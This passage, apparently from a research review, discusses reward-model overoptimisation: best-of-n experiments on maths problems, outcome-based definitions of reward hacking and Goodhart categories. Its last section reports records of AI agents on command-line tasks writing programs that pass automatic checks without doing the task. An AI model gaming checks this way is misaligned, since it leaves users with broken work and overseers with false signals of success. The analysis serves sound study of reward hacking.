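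In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly fall. When it was given the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at n = 256. Most of the fall disappeared when they replaced the question with a fixed placeholder and kept the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing question. As in extremal Goodhart, the reward model failed outside its training conditions, but every answer was in the unfamiliar format, not only those with extreme scores.

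These measurements use at most 32 responses per prompt in one data set and 256 in the other, so they don't cover the rare answers that best-of-n finds among tens of thousands of responses.

### Recent definitions based on outcomes

Some recent papers use the same terms to describe results, whatever their cause. Yano and colleagues call it reward hacking when accuracy rises with n and then falls, and Aouad and colleagues call it overoptimisation when a higher proxy score means a lower true score. Both definitions help in deciding when to stop optimising.

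*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* goes further and defines regressional and extremal Goodhart by their outcomes. Under these definitions, every reversal that Gao and colleagues measured would count as extremal, whatever its cause.

The paper applies its labels to records of AI agents cheating on command-line tasks. It classes 2,243 of them as extremal because the agents wrote programs that pass the automatic check without doing the task. But each record covers only one attempt, so it doesn't show how the outcome changes as optimisation grows stronger. To find a threshold, someone would have to let agents optimise for the check to different degrees and measure how well their programs work each time.
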